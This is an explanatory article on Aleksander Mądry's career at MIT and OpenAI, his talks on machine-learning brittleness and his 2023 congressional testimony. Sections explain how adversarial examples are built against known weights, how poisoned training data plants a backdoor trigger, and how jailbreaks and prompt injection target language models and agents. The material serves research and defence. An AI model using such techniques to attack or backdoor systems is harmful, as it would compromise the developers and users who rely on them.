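# Aleksander Mądry's public talks and interviews on AI reliability and policy

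## Aleksander Mądry's career and the record of what he has said in public

Aleksander Mądry is a Polish computer scientist, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and director of its Center for Deployable Machine Learning. In spring 2023 he went on leave from MIT to work at OpenAI, where he became the first head of Preparedness, a team that assessed catastrophic risks from the company's models. English-language news reports usually spell his name Madry.

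Mądry began as a theorist. His MIT doctorate, which he finished in 2011, dealt with fast algorithms for problems on networks, and he taught at EPFL in Lausanne before joining the MIT faculty in 2015. He then turned to machine learning and became known for his research on brittleness, the tendency of a system to fail when its input differs even slightly from its training data. He has spoken about brittleness to other researchers, to the US Congress and, after joining OpenAI, to journalists and the general public. Nearly all of his remarks concern how a model learns and what its test score means.

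### How researchers train and score a model

Machine learning produces a program from examples instead of from written rules. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 photographs, each labeled "cat" or "dog", and wants a program that can label new ones. The program, or model, is a very long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in the brightness of each pixel and returns a probability for each label. The parameters start out random, so the model's first answers are worthless.

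The researcher sets aside 200 photographs and trains the model on the other 800. For each training photograph, a computer calculates a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the right label. If the model gives the label "dog" a probability of 0.6 for a picture of a dog, the penalty is −ln 0.6, or about 0.51. The computer then works out whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the penalty, and shifts each one slightly in the direction that lowers it. On the next pass, the same picture might get a probability of 0.7, for a penalty of about 0.36. Training repeats this step many times across all 800 photographs.

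Suppose the finished model correctly labels 796 of the 800 training photographs (99.5 percent) and 184 of the 200 not used in training (92 percent). Only the lower figure is much help in predicting how well the model will work on new photographs. A model with enough parameters can get the training photographs right by storing their peculiarities, without learning anything that helps with new ones, and the 7.5-point gap suggests that some of this has happened. The 92 percent is also only an estimate, because with 200 test photographs, the score could shift by about four points either way depending on which ones the researcher happened to set aside.

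The test score can be used to predict the model's average performance on new photographs from the same source. It is no longer a reliable guide if users send in drawings or pictures from a night camera. Researchers call such a difference between the training data and the data in use a distribution shift. A model with a good average score can also still get adversarial examples wrong. These are inputs that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make the model fail.

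A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with an agreed scoring method, which lets different groups compare their models. On ImageNet, which dominated image recognition research in the 2010s, a model has to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Benchmarks become less reliable with repeated use. If a team tried fifty versions of the cat-and-dog model on the same 200 photographs, and every version had a true accuracy of 92 percent with errors independent of the others, the best of the fifty would score about 96 percent by luck. A team that published only that score would be reporting progress it had not made. When a model learns from the internet, its training data may also include the test questions and answers, so a high score may reflect recall.

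A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, learns from text by the same procedure. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model reads a stretch of tokens and returns a probability for each token that could come next, so there are often more than 100,000 possible answers instead of two. The right answer is the next token in the document, so nobody needs to label anything and developers can train on trillions of tokens. To write a reply, the software picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

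A model trained on raw text learns to continue documents. Developers turn it into an assistant by training it further on sample replies and on people's ratings of its output. For a reasoning model, they also reward correct final answers to problems in fields such as mathematics and programming, and the model learns to write out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. These systems are all harder to score than the cat-and-dog model, because one question may have many acceptable replies and people use the same model for so many things that no single test set resembles them all.

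### Mądry at OpenAI, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI announced the Preparedness team in October 2023, with Mądry as its leader. In July 2024 the company moved him from that role to research on AI reasoning, and accounts of the move differ.

The Information, the technology news site that broke the story, used "removes" in its headline and "reassigned" in its text. OpenAI's leaders had told staff that Mądry would take on a "bigger role within the research organization". A person who had seen the announcement told the site that the new job looked much less prominent than the old one. CNBC's sources also said he had been removed, and OpenAI told CNBC that he would still do core safety work. NBC Connecticut ran CNBC's report as *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*.

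Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that Mądry was working on a "very important research project" and that two other executives, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Lilian Weng, were taking over Preparedness "as part of unifying our safety work". Kaur and Biswas reported the post for Reuters in *OpenAI assigns new project to AI safety leader Madry in revamp*.

Mądry gave up a safety team and took a research post, but it is less clear whether this was a demotion. The evidence that it was comes from anonymous sources and the timing. Two months earlier, OpenAI had disbanded its team on the long-term risks of AI after both of the team's leaders announced that they were leaving. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". NBC Connecticut reported that a group of Democratic senators wrote to Altman with questions about safety less than a week after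 Mądry's move, though a letter sent afterwards is poor evidence of why the company acted. On the other hand, his new post was in reasoning, and reasoning models soon became central to OpenAI's work. The company released its first, o1, that September. Mądry did not immediately answer Reuters' request for comment, so that week's press reports give the company's and unnamed insiders' views of the move, but not his. They don't show whether he objected to how OpenAI handled safety or approved of it.

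On May 21, 2026, Mądry announced that he was leaving OpenAI. He intended to start a venture on the economic implications of AI, according to AIChief's *Aleksander Madry Exits OpenAI*. That article is weak evidence for the plan, since it is only a few unsigned lines summarising a report in The Verge, and it misdates his 2024 reassignment by a year.

Mądry returned to OpenAI five months later. *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (Duran San Juan, 2026), an article on the news site Infobae, quotes his announcement on X in Spanish translation. Mądry wrote that when he left, he had felt that making AI more useful to people was most important. Since then, he wrote, AI progress had entered a different regime, and solving the safety problems of increasingly capable systems had to become a central priority. He added that his time away had ended up looking more like a sabbatical.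 *Prioridad central* (2026), an article in the newspaper La Nación, also reports that he resigned in May and returned in October to work with Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

Pachocki and Altman both replied in public and described the job a little differently. Pachocki wrote that he had asked Mądry to come back and work with him on the pace and implications of AI progress, and on how these should shape OpenAI's strategy. Altman thanked Mądry for agreeing to take charge of the safety challenges on the way to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Altman's wording suggests responsibility for an outcome, rather than the strategic advisory role that Pachocki's suggests. Mądry was also not simply returning to his old post. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) recounts a Financial Times report, disputed by OpenAI, that the company disbanded the Preparedness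 team in July.

Mądry's October post is his fullest explanation of his moves. In it, he attributes both his departure and his return to a change in his estimate of how fast AI was advancing. That may well be the whole story, but people seldom list their disagreements with an employer when they announce that they are rejoining it.

### The public occasions and what survives of them

Mądry has spoken as an academic with no employer in the AI industry, in a personal capacity while working at an AI company, and as an officer of that company. The table lists the main occasions.

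| Date | Venue | Capacity | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 to early 2023 | Research talks, among them a tutorial with Zico Kolter at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in December 2018 | Academic | Slides and recordings; for the tutorial, also written notes with code |
| March 8, 2023 | Hearing of a House Oversight subcommittee on advances in AI | Academic | Written statement, transcript, video |
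| June 13, 2023 | Hearing of a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on AI and human rights | Private person, on leave from MIT at OpenAI | Written statement, video |
| October 2023 to July 2024 | Talks and press interviews about Preparedness | Company officer | Quotations in news reports, recordings of some talks |
| May 21, 2026 | Announcement that he was leaving OpenAI | Departing employee | Press summaries |
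| October 2026 | Post on X about his return | Returning employee | Quotations in the press, some in translation |

Mądry's written statements to Congress are the best evidence of his considered views on policy, because a witness drafts such a statement in advance, decides what to include, and submits it under his own name for publication by a committee. A statement is also meant to persuade legislators who have little time, so it may leave out conditions that a research paper would attach to a technical claim. Where a statement and a paper differ on how a model behaves, the paper is the more reliable source for the finding, though the statement better shows what he wanted Congress to do about it.

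A transcript or recording of a hearing also includes his answers to members' questions, which can show how firmly he holds a position and what he will concede when pressed. He improvises these answers, often under a limit of about five minutes for each member, so a loose phrase in one should not outweigh a careful one in the written text.

Slides are less dependable on their own, because speakers write them as prompts for a talk and may give the qualifications only aloud. If a slide has the word "fails" next to a model and some input, the speaker might mean one photograph or nine in ten. Readers can usually work out which from a recording or from the paper behind the slide.

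Press quotations need the most care because the reporter picks the sentence and often leaves out the question that prompted it. Much of the news coverage of Mądry's career relies on other people's descriptions. The phrase "bigger role" came from OpenAI's leadership, and a person whom The Information did not name judged the role to be a lesser one. Translation is also a problem because the Spanish word *seguridad*, which Duran San Juan uses throughout for the subject of Mądry's new work, can mean safety (preventing a system from causing harm) or security (protecting it from attackers). His record at Preparedness and the context of the post point to safety, but the Spanish text alone is ambiguous.

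The capacity in which Mądry spoke also matters, because an officer who explains his company's policy is doing his job. We can learn from such an interview what the company wanted to make public, but not whether he believes it, though he may. OpenAI also had a commercial interest in how Congress regulated AI, and Mądry worked there by June 2023, even if he testified for himself. The dates of his claims provide a partial check. If he made a claim as a professor, in March 2023 or earlier, and repeated it after he joined OpenAI, his job there is unlikely to be the reason he holds it. This check isn't available for a claim that first appears while he was head of Preparedness, so such a claim needs support from evidence outside the company.

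## The talks on why machine learning systems fail unexpectedly

Mądry opened an MIT symposium on November 20, 2018, with a talk on whether anyone can rely on machine learning. One slide of his *Robustness and Interpretability* is titled "The Big Lie of (Supervised) ML". In supervised learning, a model learns from labeled examples. Training and test photographs usually come from the same cameras and the same labelers. Mądry complained that people then use the model on data from other sources and still quote the test score. He showed the chart of ImageNet error rates, which fell steeply between 2010 and 2017, a real improvement but one measured only on more ImageNet photographs.

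"Lie" is a strong word for an assumption that textbooks state openly. In MIT News' *3Q*, the interview that followed the symposium, Mądry said more mildly that the assumption "tends to be too optimistic", and he gave two medical examples from a talk by his colleague David Sontag. In one, a radiologist found widespread errors in the labels of a large public database of chest X-rays. A test set drawn from that database would contain the same errors, so a model could score well by reproducing them. In the other, a disaster makes a hospital's emergency records sparser, and a model that ignores the change predicts badly. Only the second example is a case of distribution shift, because in the first the labels are wrong even though new patients may look just like the old ones.

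Mądry also objected that the score is an average. He told MIT News that researchers had struggled to reach even average performance, and that the next hurdle was worst-case performance. A model that labels 92 percent of photographs correctly is good enough for sorting holiday pictures, but the 8 percent it gets wrong matter more in a self-driving car. An attacker who can choose the input will also choose one that the model gets wrong.

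In MIT's *Minimizing Risk* (2020), Mądry asked a general audience, "Is AI ready for us?" His example was a résumé-screening tool whose two top predictors of job performance were being named Jared and having played lacrosse in high school. In a later talk, "Why Do ML Models Fail?", he blamed such behavior largely on "human-ML misalignment", a mismatch between how people expect a model to work and how it actually works. According to the abstract in insideHPC's *Video Highlights*, he looked for the causes in how researchers build datasets, train models and evaluate them.

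### Three ways for a model to fail

Mądry sorted the failures into three kinds in *Robust ML: Where Are We?*, his keynote on September 7, 2023, at a workshop on automated vehicles held by NIST, the US standards agency. The slides are undated, but the schedule in NIST's *Standards and Performance Metrics for On-Road Automated Vehicles Workshop* (2023) lists the talk on the third day, and *Standards and Performance Metrics for On-Road Automated Vehicles* (Schlenoff, Kootbally and colleagues, 2024) gives the workshop's dates as September 5–8. He was working at OpenAI by then, but all three kinds already appear in his 2018 slides.

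He began with adversarial examples. On his slide, a model labels a photograph "airplane" with 91 percent confidence. Someone then adds a pattern too faint for a person to see, and the model labels the photograph "radiator" with 99 percent confidence.

A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model sorts gray photographs of 100 by 100 pixels into cats and dogs, and each pixel's brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The model multiplies each of the 10,000 brightness values by a weight, +0.1 for half of the pixels and −0.1 for the rest, and adds the results to get a total, s. The model's probability for "cat" is 1/(1 + e^−s), so a positive total means "cat". In one cat photograph, the pixels with positive weights have an average brightness of 0.502 and the others 0.498. The total is 500 × 0.502 − 500 × 0.498 = 2, which gives "cat" a probability of 88 percent.

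An attacker who knows the weights now darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.005 and brightens every other pixel by the same amount, which is little more than one step on the 256-step scale of an ordinary image file. Each change lowers the total by only 0.0005, but together the 10,000 changes lower it by 5, from 2 to −3, and the model gives "dog" a probability of 95 percent. If the attacker had chosen the direction of each change at random, most of the changes would have canceled out, and the total would typically have moved by about 0.05. That is why Mądry describes the pattern on his slide as "noise (NOT random)", and why testing a model on photographs with random noise added would not reveal the weakness.

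Data poisoning happens during training. An attacker adds a small yellow square to some photographs of dogs, changes their labels to "cat" and slips them into the training data. The model learns that the square means "cat", because this rule lowers the penalty on the altered photographs without raising it on the others. Its test score stays high, since no test photograph contains the square. Once the model is in use, the attacker can get the answer "cat" for any picture by adding the square.

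Mądry taught a tutorial, *Adversarial Robustness*, in December 2018 with Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. They described a backdoor planted by poisoning the training data as undetectable and as giving "an almost total control over the model". They thought an older kind of poisoning, which aims to lower accuracy in general, was less of a problem for deep learning than for classical methods. Deep learning needs so much data that developers can't easily avoid the risk by choosing their sources carefully.

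Distribution shift, the last of the three, can cause failures without an attacker. If a new camera darkens the edges of its pictures, and the positive weights in the cat-and-dog model are mostly near the edges, the model will start to classify cats as dogs.

In 2018 Mądry summarized the dangers from attackers as three mock commandments. The first forbids training on data one doesn't fully trust. The second forbids giving access to the model or its outputs to anyone who isn't completely trusted, since an outsider who can send queries can copy the model or search for adversarial examples. The third reads "Thou shall not fully trust the predictions of your model". Mądry did not propose obeying all three, which would rule out running a public chatbot. On his next slide, he asked "Are we doomed?" and answered no.

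### Training against the worst case

Mądry's remedy was to make the attack part of the training. He and four co-authors set it out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), with this objective:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\; \ell(\theta;\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here x is an input, such as a photograph, and y is its correct label. D is the source of these pairs, and 𝔼 is the average over that source. The model's parameters are θ. The attacker's change to the input is δ, and Δ is the set of allowed changes, such as all those that move no pixel by more than 0.005. The penalty for the model's answer to the altered input is ℓ. For each example, the attacker picks the allowed change that makes the penalty largest (max). The developer then looks for the parameters that make the average of these worst penalties as small as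 possible (min).

The computer alternates between the two jobs. It first keeps the parameters fixed, works out whether a small increase in each pixel would raise the penalty, and changes the pixels accordingly. Then it keeps the altered photograph fixed and adjusts the parameters as in ordinary training. For the cat photograph above, the ordinary penalty is about 0.13 and the worst-case penalty about 3.05. Training on the worst-case penalty will push the model away from weights that depend on thousands of faint differences in brightness.

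Mądry and Kolter acknowledged that robust training is harder, needs larger models, and may need more data. They cited a theorem about an artificial kind of data with d values per input. For this data, a single example is enough to build a classifier that is right more than 99 percent of the time, but the number of examples needed to build one that beats guessing under attack grows with √d.

Protecting a model against attack can also lower its accuracy on ordinary inputs, as in the cat-and-dog model. Suppose cats in general have the averages 0.502 and 0.498, dogs have the reverse, and each pixel varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. A guess based on one pixel would be right 50.8 percent of the time, barely better than chance. A guess based on all 10,000 pixels would be right 97.7 percent of the time, so a model trained in the ordinary way will use them. Mądry and Kolter called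 such a sum of weak signals a "meta-feature". Suppose the photographs also contain one strong signal, such as the shape of the ears, that is right 90 percent of the time and that no small change can alter. Under attack, a model that relies on the pixels is right about 0.1 percent of the time, while one that relies on the ears is still right 90 percent of the time. On ordinary photographs, however, the model that relies on the ears is 7.7 percentage points less accurate.

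*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023), a survey of attacks in the research literature and in real life, argues that many organizations should not use robust training. It found that many of the threats are unlikely, or that safeguards outside the model handle them better. This is a good argument against robust training as a routine precaution, but it doesn't address Mądry's other reason for studying attacks, which was to find out what models learn.

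### A model that learned from mislabeled images

*Adversarial Examples are not Bugs, they are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed that attacks work by altering patterns that do predict the right answer. Many researchers had regarded adversarial examples as glitches caused by too little data or by the large number of pixels. Mądry, the paper's last author, discussed it in April 2020 on the TWIML podcast episode *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features with Aleksandar Madry*. The episode's description presents adversarial examples as perhaps undesirable, "but still working as designed".

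The paper defines a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled so that its average is 0 and its variance is 1. Let the label y be +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. A feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero, so the number tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robust if that average stays above zero after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every input. A non-robust feature is useful but not robust. An example is the pixel total from the cat-and-dog model, divided by √5 to bring its variance to 1. For this feature, the average of y · f(x) is 0.89 in ordinary use and −1.34 under attack.

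To find out whether real photographs contain such features, the researchers trained an ordinary model, then computed a small change to a photograph of a dog that made the model classify it as a cat. They labeled the altered photograph "cat", though it still looked like a dog to a person. They altered and relabeled every training photograph in this way, trained a new model from scratch on the results, and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

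To a person, the images in the new training set would have looked mislabeled. A model that learned only from visible shapes would have called new dogs "cat" and scored far below 50 percent. In *Adversarial Robustness: Theory, Practice, and Beyond*, Mądry reported that the model scored 78 percent on the dogs and cats of CIFAR, a standard collection of tiny color photographs. When all ten CIFAR-10 classes were used, each relabeled as a fixed other class, the model scored 43.7 percent, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

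The invisible changes must therefore have contained information that also holds for real dogs and cats. Mądry's slides replace the animals' names with "tap" and "toc" to put the audience in the model's position. Someone who has never seen either animal and is told only to get the labels right has no reason to rely on ears rather than a faint texture.

The online journal Distill published six comments on the paper that August. Two of the commenters, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, had been skeptical but independently replicated the experiment, according to *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019).

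Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, disputed that all attacks exploit useful features. He devised a method for making image changes that fool one model but not ten others trained for the same task. In one test, these changes fooled their target 98.6 percent of the time and a newly trained model 0.8 percent of the time. Changes made with the standard method fooled the new model 52.1 percent of the time. When he repeated the relabeling experiment with his own method, the new model scored only 2.5 percent on correctly labeled photographs, so these changes contained nothing useful about the real classes. He also trained a network to tell all-black images from all-white ones, with some noise and a tenth of the labels wrong. The task has a simple solution that withstands large changes, but a tiny change flipped the network's answer on almost every test image.

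Mądry and his co-authors accepted these results in their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019). They wrote that they had never meant to say that adversarial examples cannot be bugs, only that fixing bugs will not be enough while other attacks exploit useful features. They also counted Nakkiran's result in their favor, because the attacks without useful features were the ones that failed to transfer to other models.

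The reply is sound, since a single well-replicated case is enough to show that useful non-robust features exist. How heavily models depend on them is less clear. The authors wrote that their new model had followed the hidden patterns more than the visible shapes. But in one of Nakkiran's two replications with the standard recipe, 23.7 percent of the answers fitted the hidden patterns and 40.4 percent fitted the visible shapes. He used different limits on the size of the changes, which may explain the difference. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) later questioned whether the patterns count as useful features at all, because the patterns in the 2019 datasets came from models trained on labels.

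### Models as engineering components

If some of the weakness lies in the data, developers can't remove it by debugging the model. In the NIST keynote, Mądry asked what to do in safety-critical settings and first gave the answer of older engineering fields: "Try to turn ML models into reliable and abstractable components". A component is abstractable if an engineer can use it without knowing how it works inside, as a bridge designer can rely on a steel beam's rated strength without studying its crystals. Mądry pointed to robust control theory, the mathematics of keeping a machine stable when conditions differ from the plan.

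For a machine learning model, this would require stating precisely what it must do on which inputs, and proving that it does so. Researchers had done both for small pixel changes. Besides robust training, Mądry listed verification, which proves that no allowed change to a given input can change the model's answer, and randomized smoothing, which masks fragile patterns by adding random noise to the input.

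He then argued against this approach because a rule such as "no pixel moves by more than 0.005" is easy to write down but covers few of the things that go wrong. On a slide showing a ship in varying weather, at different times of day and with different hull colors, he asks whether anyone can really find an explicit specification for all these variations. He saw the same difficulty with poisoning and distribution shift. He also wrote that a full specification "goes against what we need ML for", presumably because people use machine learning when they cannot write down the rules.

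Mądry instead wanted "Monitoring (& auditing)—not certification", with tools that help people find and repair failures. One tool looks for groups of inputs that a model consistently gets wrong, such as cats outdoors. Another edits how a model handles a single concept, so that it treats snow under a police car as it would treat road. A third traces an answer to the training examples that influenced it most. He expected these tools only to give people "just enough dependable insight", not to make large systems fully understandable.

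This was a change from 2018, when he told MIT News that guarantees were "necessary and not insurmountable". The official summary by Schlenoff and colleagues covers the three failure modes and the need to control how data affects a model's decisions, but not his case against certification.

Monitoring works only if someone notices a failure and can act in time. *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World* (Carchidi, 2026) describes a December 2025 power outage in San Francisco that knocked out traffic signals. Some of Waymo's self-driving cars stopped in the street, and so many needed help at once that the company's remote operators appear to have been overwhelmed. For safety-critical uses, Carchidi wants guarantees that a model is accurate and consistent, meaning that it always gives the same output for the same input. He argues that current language models are neither. He proposes that the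 US government coordinate $1.5 billion of research over five years into neuro-symbolic AI, which combines learned networks with explicit rules.

Mądry's objection applies to this plan too, because someone would have to write rules for the dead traffic signals and everything else that can happen on a road. Consistency also offers limited protection, since the cat-and-dog model above is consistent and still gives the attacker the same wrong answer every time.

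### Whether larger models are more robust

Most of these results concern image classifiers from before 2023. Attacks on today's language models usually use text. In a jailbreak, a user phrases a request so that the model breaks its developer's rules. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in a web page or an email that an AI agent will read while it works for somebody else.

Kolter still studies such attacks. In *Red-Teaming after Mythos*, a 2026 Latent Space interview with him and Matt Fredrikson, his co-founder at the security company Gray Swan, Kolter said that models were getting better at resisting attacks because of explicit training, not because they were getting bigger. Fredrikson described a chart that compares models' scores on a hard science test with how often attackers succeeded against them, and he saw essentially no correlation. Kolter saw a small one, but thought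 that differences in safety training might be distorting the comparison. This fits what he and Mądry taught in 2018, because ordinary training does nothing to discourage fragile patterns, whatever the size of the model.

Giving models time to reason may help more than making them larger. *Paradigms and Robustness*, a talk given soon after OpenAI released o1, presents the company's own finding that its models resisted a standard set of jailbreaks much better when they could reason before answering. The speaker attributed this to the model no longer having to decode a disguised request, answer it and judge its safety all at once.

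Gray Swan also sells a separate filter that checks a model's inputs and outputs. The company trains the filter using its own automated attacker, much as robust training pits an attacker against a model. Both founders thus have a commercial interest in convincing customers that models need outside protection, and Kolter sits on OpenAI's board. But some of their evidence weakens that case. In a contest that Gray Swan ran, attackers tried to deceive people or AI agents doing the same tasks in a web browser. Skilled attackers succeeded against people 60 to 70 percent of the time, and people came fourth in the ranking. Against a couple of the models, attackers found only a handful of successful tricks.

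Crude messages that no person would believe still fooled leading models, so Fredrikson did not conclude that the agents were safer than people. The contest's attackers were human, and in a separate comparison with a fixed time limit, Gray Swan's automated attacker found more weaknesses than human testers did. A model that resisted attacks in the contest might therefore do worse against an automated attacker.

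## The testimony to Congress in March and June 2023

Mądry testified before Congress twice in the first half of 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release. In March he told a House subcommittee how AI systems like ChatGPT fail and how companies were building them on top of one another. In June he told a Senate subcommittee how they might affect the information people rely on.

### A riddle about feathers and gold

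Mądry (2023), in *Written Statement of Aleksander Mądry*, warned the House that brittleness had carried over from older systems to ChatGPT. When asked whether a pound of feathers or two pounds of gold weighed more, ChatGPT answered that they weighed the same. Mądry thought this was probably because the question resembled the well-known riddle, which has a pound of each, and "the same" would usually have followed such questions in ChatGPT's training data.

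Mądry traced hallucinations, which are fluent but false answers, to the same over-reliance on training data. They tend to occur when questions are unfamiliar, so a careful person might expect them. A mistake on the riddle is harder to guard against because the question looks ordinary. A newer model that answers the riddle correctly may only be recalling the answer from online discussions of it.

Mądry's second warning was against thinking of these tools as human. In a footnote, he described asking ChatGPT how many countries start with the letter V. It answered that there were none, missing Vietnam and Venezuela, and when asked to confirm, it replied that it was sure. A person who says they are sure has usually thought again, whereas ChatGPT only generated more text that was likely to follow.

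He thought regulators could make the same mistake. Some laws require whoever makes a decision to explain it to the person affected, so a rejected loan applicant, for example, can ask the loan officer for a reason. Mądry called it misguided to apply this rule to chatbots, because even experts did not know why ChatGPT wrote what it wrote. A chatbot generates an explanation the same way it generates any other text, and nothing in that process ensures that the explanation reflects how it reached the decision. It might tell a job applicant that he lacked experience, because rejection letters often give that reason, when his address had been the deciding factor.

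Loan officers, like models, can give false reasons for their decisions, but a court can cross-examine them and punish them for lying. An investigator would learn more about a model's decision by changing the address on the application and running it again than by questioning the model. Mądry wanted a separate technical and legal framework for decisions made by AI, which he said researchers were still working out.

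### From a base model to a rejected applicant

Mądry's main example for the House was hiring. An employer that wants AI to screen applicants will probably buy a tool instead of building one. The tool's vendor may use other companies' products to transcribe interviews, summarize text and extract key facts, and those products may run on a base model such as GPT. Mądry called these layers the AI supply chain. He expected a great many companies to build on base models but few to develop their own, because of the cost. More than 900 organizations were already using OpenAI's base models.

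Suppose a woman records a job interview. One product turns her speech into text, another condenses the text into a paragraph, and the hiring tool turns the paragraph into a score. The employer rejects everyone below a cutoff. Suppose, as Mądry did, that the base model is biased against graduates of her high school. The summary then describes her a little less warmly than it should. The hiring tool's vendor sees only the summary and the employer sees only the score, so neither has reason to suspect that her school affected the score.

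She can apply elsewhere, but this may not help. If ten employers use tools that each wrongly reject 30 percent of qualified applicants, and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is about six in a million. If all ten tools share one flaw from the same base model, the chance is 30 percent. Each tool has the same error rate in both cases, so no employer could discover the difference by testing only its own tool.

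Mądry told the House that AI, unlike ordinary software, was "not particularly well suited" to this kind of layering, and he gave three reasons. One was that AI systems interact in a non-modular way, so connecting two of them can change how each behaves. The summarizer may work well on written text but badly on transcripts full of misheard words, which are more common for applicants with strong accents. Both vendors can then produce good test results even though neither has tested the combination.

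Different tools' training data can also overlap without anyone noticing. An employer might buy a second screening tool as a check and reject only applicants whom both tools reject. If each tool wrongly rejects 10 percent and their errors are independent, the pair will wrongly reject 1 percent. If both vendors trained on the same résumés, the figure could be close to 10 percent. The employer still believes it has taken a precaution, and neither vendor knows what data the other used.

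His third reason was that AI systems come without performance guarantees. If a steel beam breaks, investigators can check whether it fell short of its rating or the builder overloaded it. The developer of a base model promises no particular error rate on résumés, so the vendor has no figure to use in its calculations and investigators have no standard to check the model against. Mądry warned that such systems could fail "despite everyone involved fulfilling their duty of care". That is a serious problem for negligence law, which normally requires someone to have been careless.

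He asked who should take the blame if the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission found the hiring policy discriminatory, and who should fix it. The first question is easier than he made it sound, because US law can already hold an employer liable for a screening test that produces unequal results without justification, even if nobody meant to discriminate. But an employer that pays damages still can't repair a base model it has never seen, so the question of who should fix the problem remains open. His worry about a base model suddenly going offline also applies to ordinary software. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers.

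### What the House witnesses wanted

Gerald Connolly, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, doubted that Congress would regulate AI any faster than it had regulated social media. Mądry replied that regulation is a very important tool but that Congress should not rush it, and that even rushed rules might come too late, according to the hearing transcript, *Advances in AI* (House Committee on Oversight and Accountability, 2023). He said government could not "abdicate AI to the big tech", and he wanted it to start by asking companies what their algorithms are meant to achieve, how anyone will know whether they achieve it, and how the public can influence the goals.

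Courthouse News' *AI experts warn against abdicating regulation to Big Tech* reported that the panel wanted Congress to "act now" to regulate AI. That fits some of the witnesses better than it fits Mądry. MIT News' *MIT professor to Congress* is closer to the transcript and describes his questions as a precursor to regulation.

Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was more specific about rules and more worried about China. In *Written Testimony of Dr. Eric Schmidt*, Schmidt (2023) proposed that online platforms establish where their content comes from, know who their users are, publish the algorithms that select content, and take responsibility for those algorithms. At the hearing he called competition with China a national emergency and joked that Europe would lead in regulation and so in nothing else. Scott Crowder of IBM mostly asked for public investment in quantum computing.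 On AI, he recommended that companies govern themselves through a chief ethics official and an ethics board, as IBM did.

Merve Hickok, who chaired the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research organization, was the most impatient witness. In *Testimony and Statement for the Record*, Hickok (2023) answered "no" to the question in the hearing's title, whether the country was ready for a tech revolution. She asked Congress for laws on algorithmic transparency, bias and corporate accountability, and warned that it might be too late to act if Congress waited for harms to appear.

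Mądry's plan was the easiest of these to start, but his own account of the technology implies limits to what it could achieve. A company could truthfully answer that it trained a model to predict the next word and then to produce answers its raters preferred, and Congress would still not know how the model treats job applicants. Publishing algorithms, as Schmidt proposed, has the same weakness when the algorithm is a language model. Hickok wanted decisions that outsiders could trace and replicate, which would reveal more, but this depends on auditing methods that Mądry considered immature.

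The subcommittee's chair, Nancy Mace, also asked whether AI could endanger humanity's existence. Mądry, who seven months later was leading a team on catastrophic risks, said he was not too worried about a Terminator-style scenario. He feared something "more mundane" but very corrosive, in which companies maximized profit and adoption as social media companies had.

### AI and the information people rely on

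In his second *Written Statement of Aleksander Mądry* (2023), for the Senate hearing on June 13, Mądry focused only on realistic AI-generated content. He argued that AI made such content cheap to produce and that people instinctively assume fluent language comes from a human. Criminals could automate phishing, with a tailored conversation for each victim, or edit someone's photos into compromising scenes and demand money. Bots could pass the tests that websites use to keep them out. A scammer had already imitated the voice of another witness's daughter to fake a kidnapping, according to Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Senate Hearing on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2023), which identifies the witness as Jennifer DeStefano.

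Mądry described a scenario in which an AI agent befriends someone on Facebook. It chats about sports, movies and food, and occasionally slips in some politics or a product endorsement. One person could run a whole campaign with such agents, without recruiting volunteers. He also thought that lonely people could become addicted to these agents, and that courts and contracts would suffer once anyone could fake any record.

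His first remedy was the watermark, a hidden signature in AI-generated content. In one method for text, the software uses the previous token to sort the possible next tokens into a "green" half and a "red" half, then makes the green ones slightly more likely. Readers don't notice the change, but a detector with the sorting rule can count the green tokens. Ordinary text of 200 tokens should have about 100, so a text with 140 almost certainly has the watermark. If someone rewrites half of that text, the count might fall to 120. A school that used 120 as its threshold would wrongly flag about 3 of every 1,000 honest essays, because ordinary text sometimes reaches that count by chance.

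Mądry expected an arms race between watermarks and tools for removing them, and pointed out that a watermark requires the AI developer's cooperation. He also described "immunizing" photos against AI editing, a technique he had worked on. It puts adversarial examples to good use by making the editing model fail.

A provenance certificate shows where a file came from. For example, a camera could sign each photograph with a secret cryptographic key, and anyone could use the matching public key to check that the file had not changed since. The certificate would not prove that the scene was real, since a camera can photograph a screen. Mądry said that none of these tools would be foolproof and that they could only add "friction".

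He also proposed mandatory labels on AI-generated content for consumers. He admitted that labels would hamper the fake friend only if its operator obeyed the rule, and that people might stop noticing them, as they had with cookie notices. He suggested that providers of powerful AI identify their customers and report suspicious activity to agencies such as the FBI, an idea borrowed from laws against money laundering. He did not discuss how this would affect privacy or how it would apply to someone running a model on their own computer.

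His last remedy was AI literacy. He argued that people should learn to recognize AI and to assume that content is fake until someone proves otherwise. This advice could worsen one of the problems he had described, because a politician can more easily dismiss a genuine recording if everyone distrusts unverified ones.

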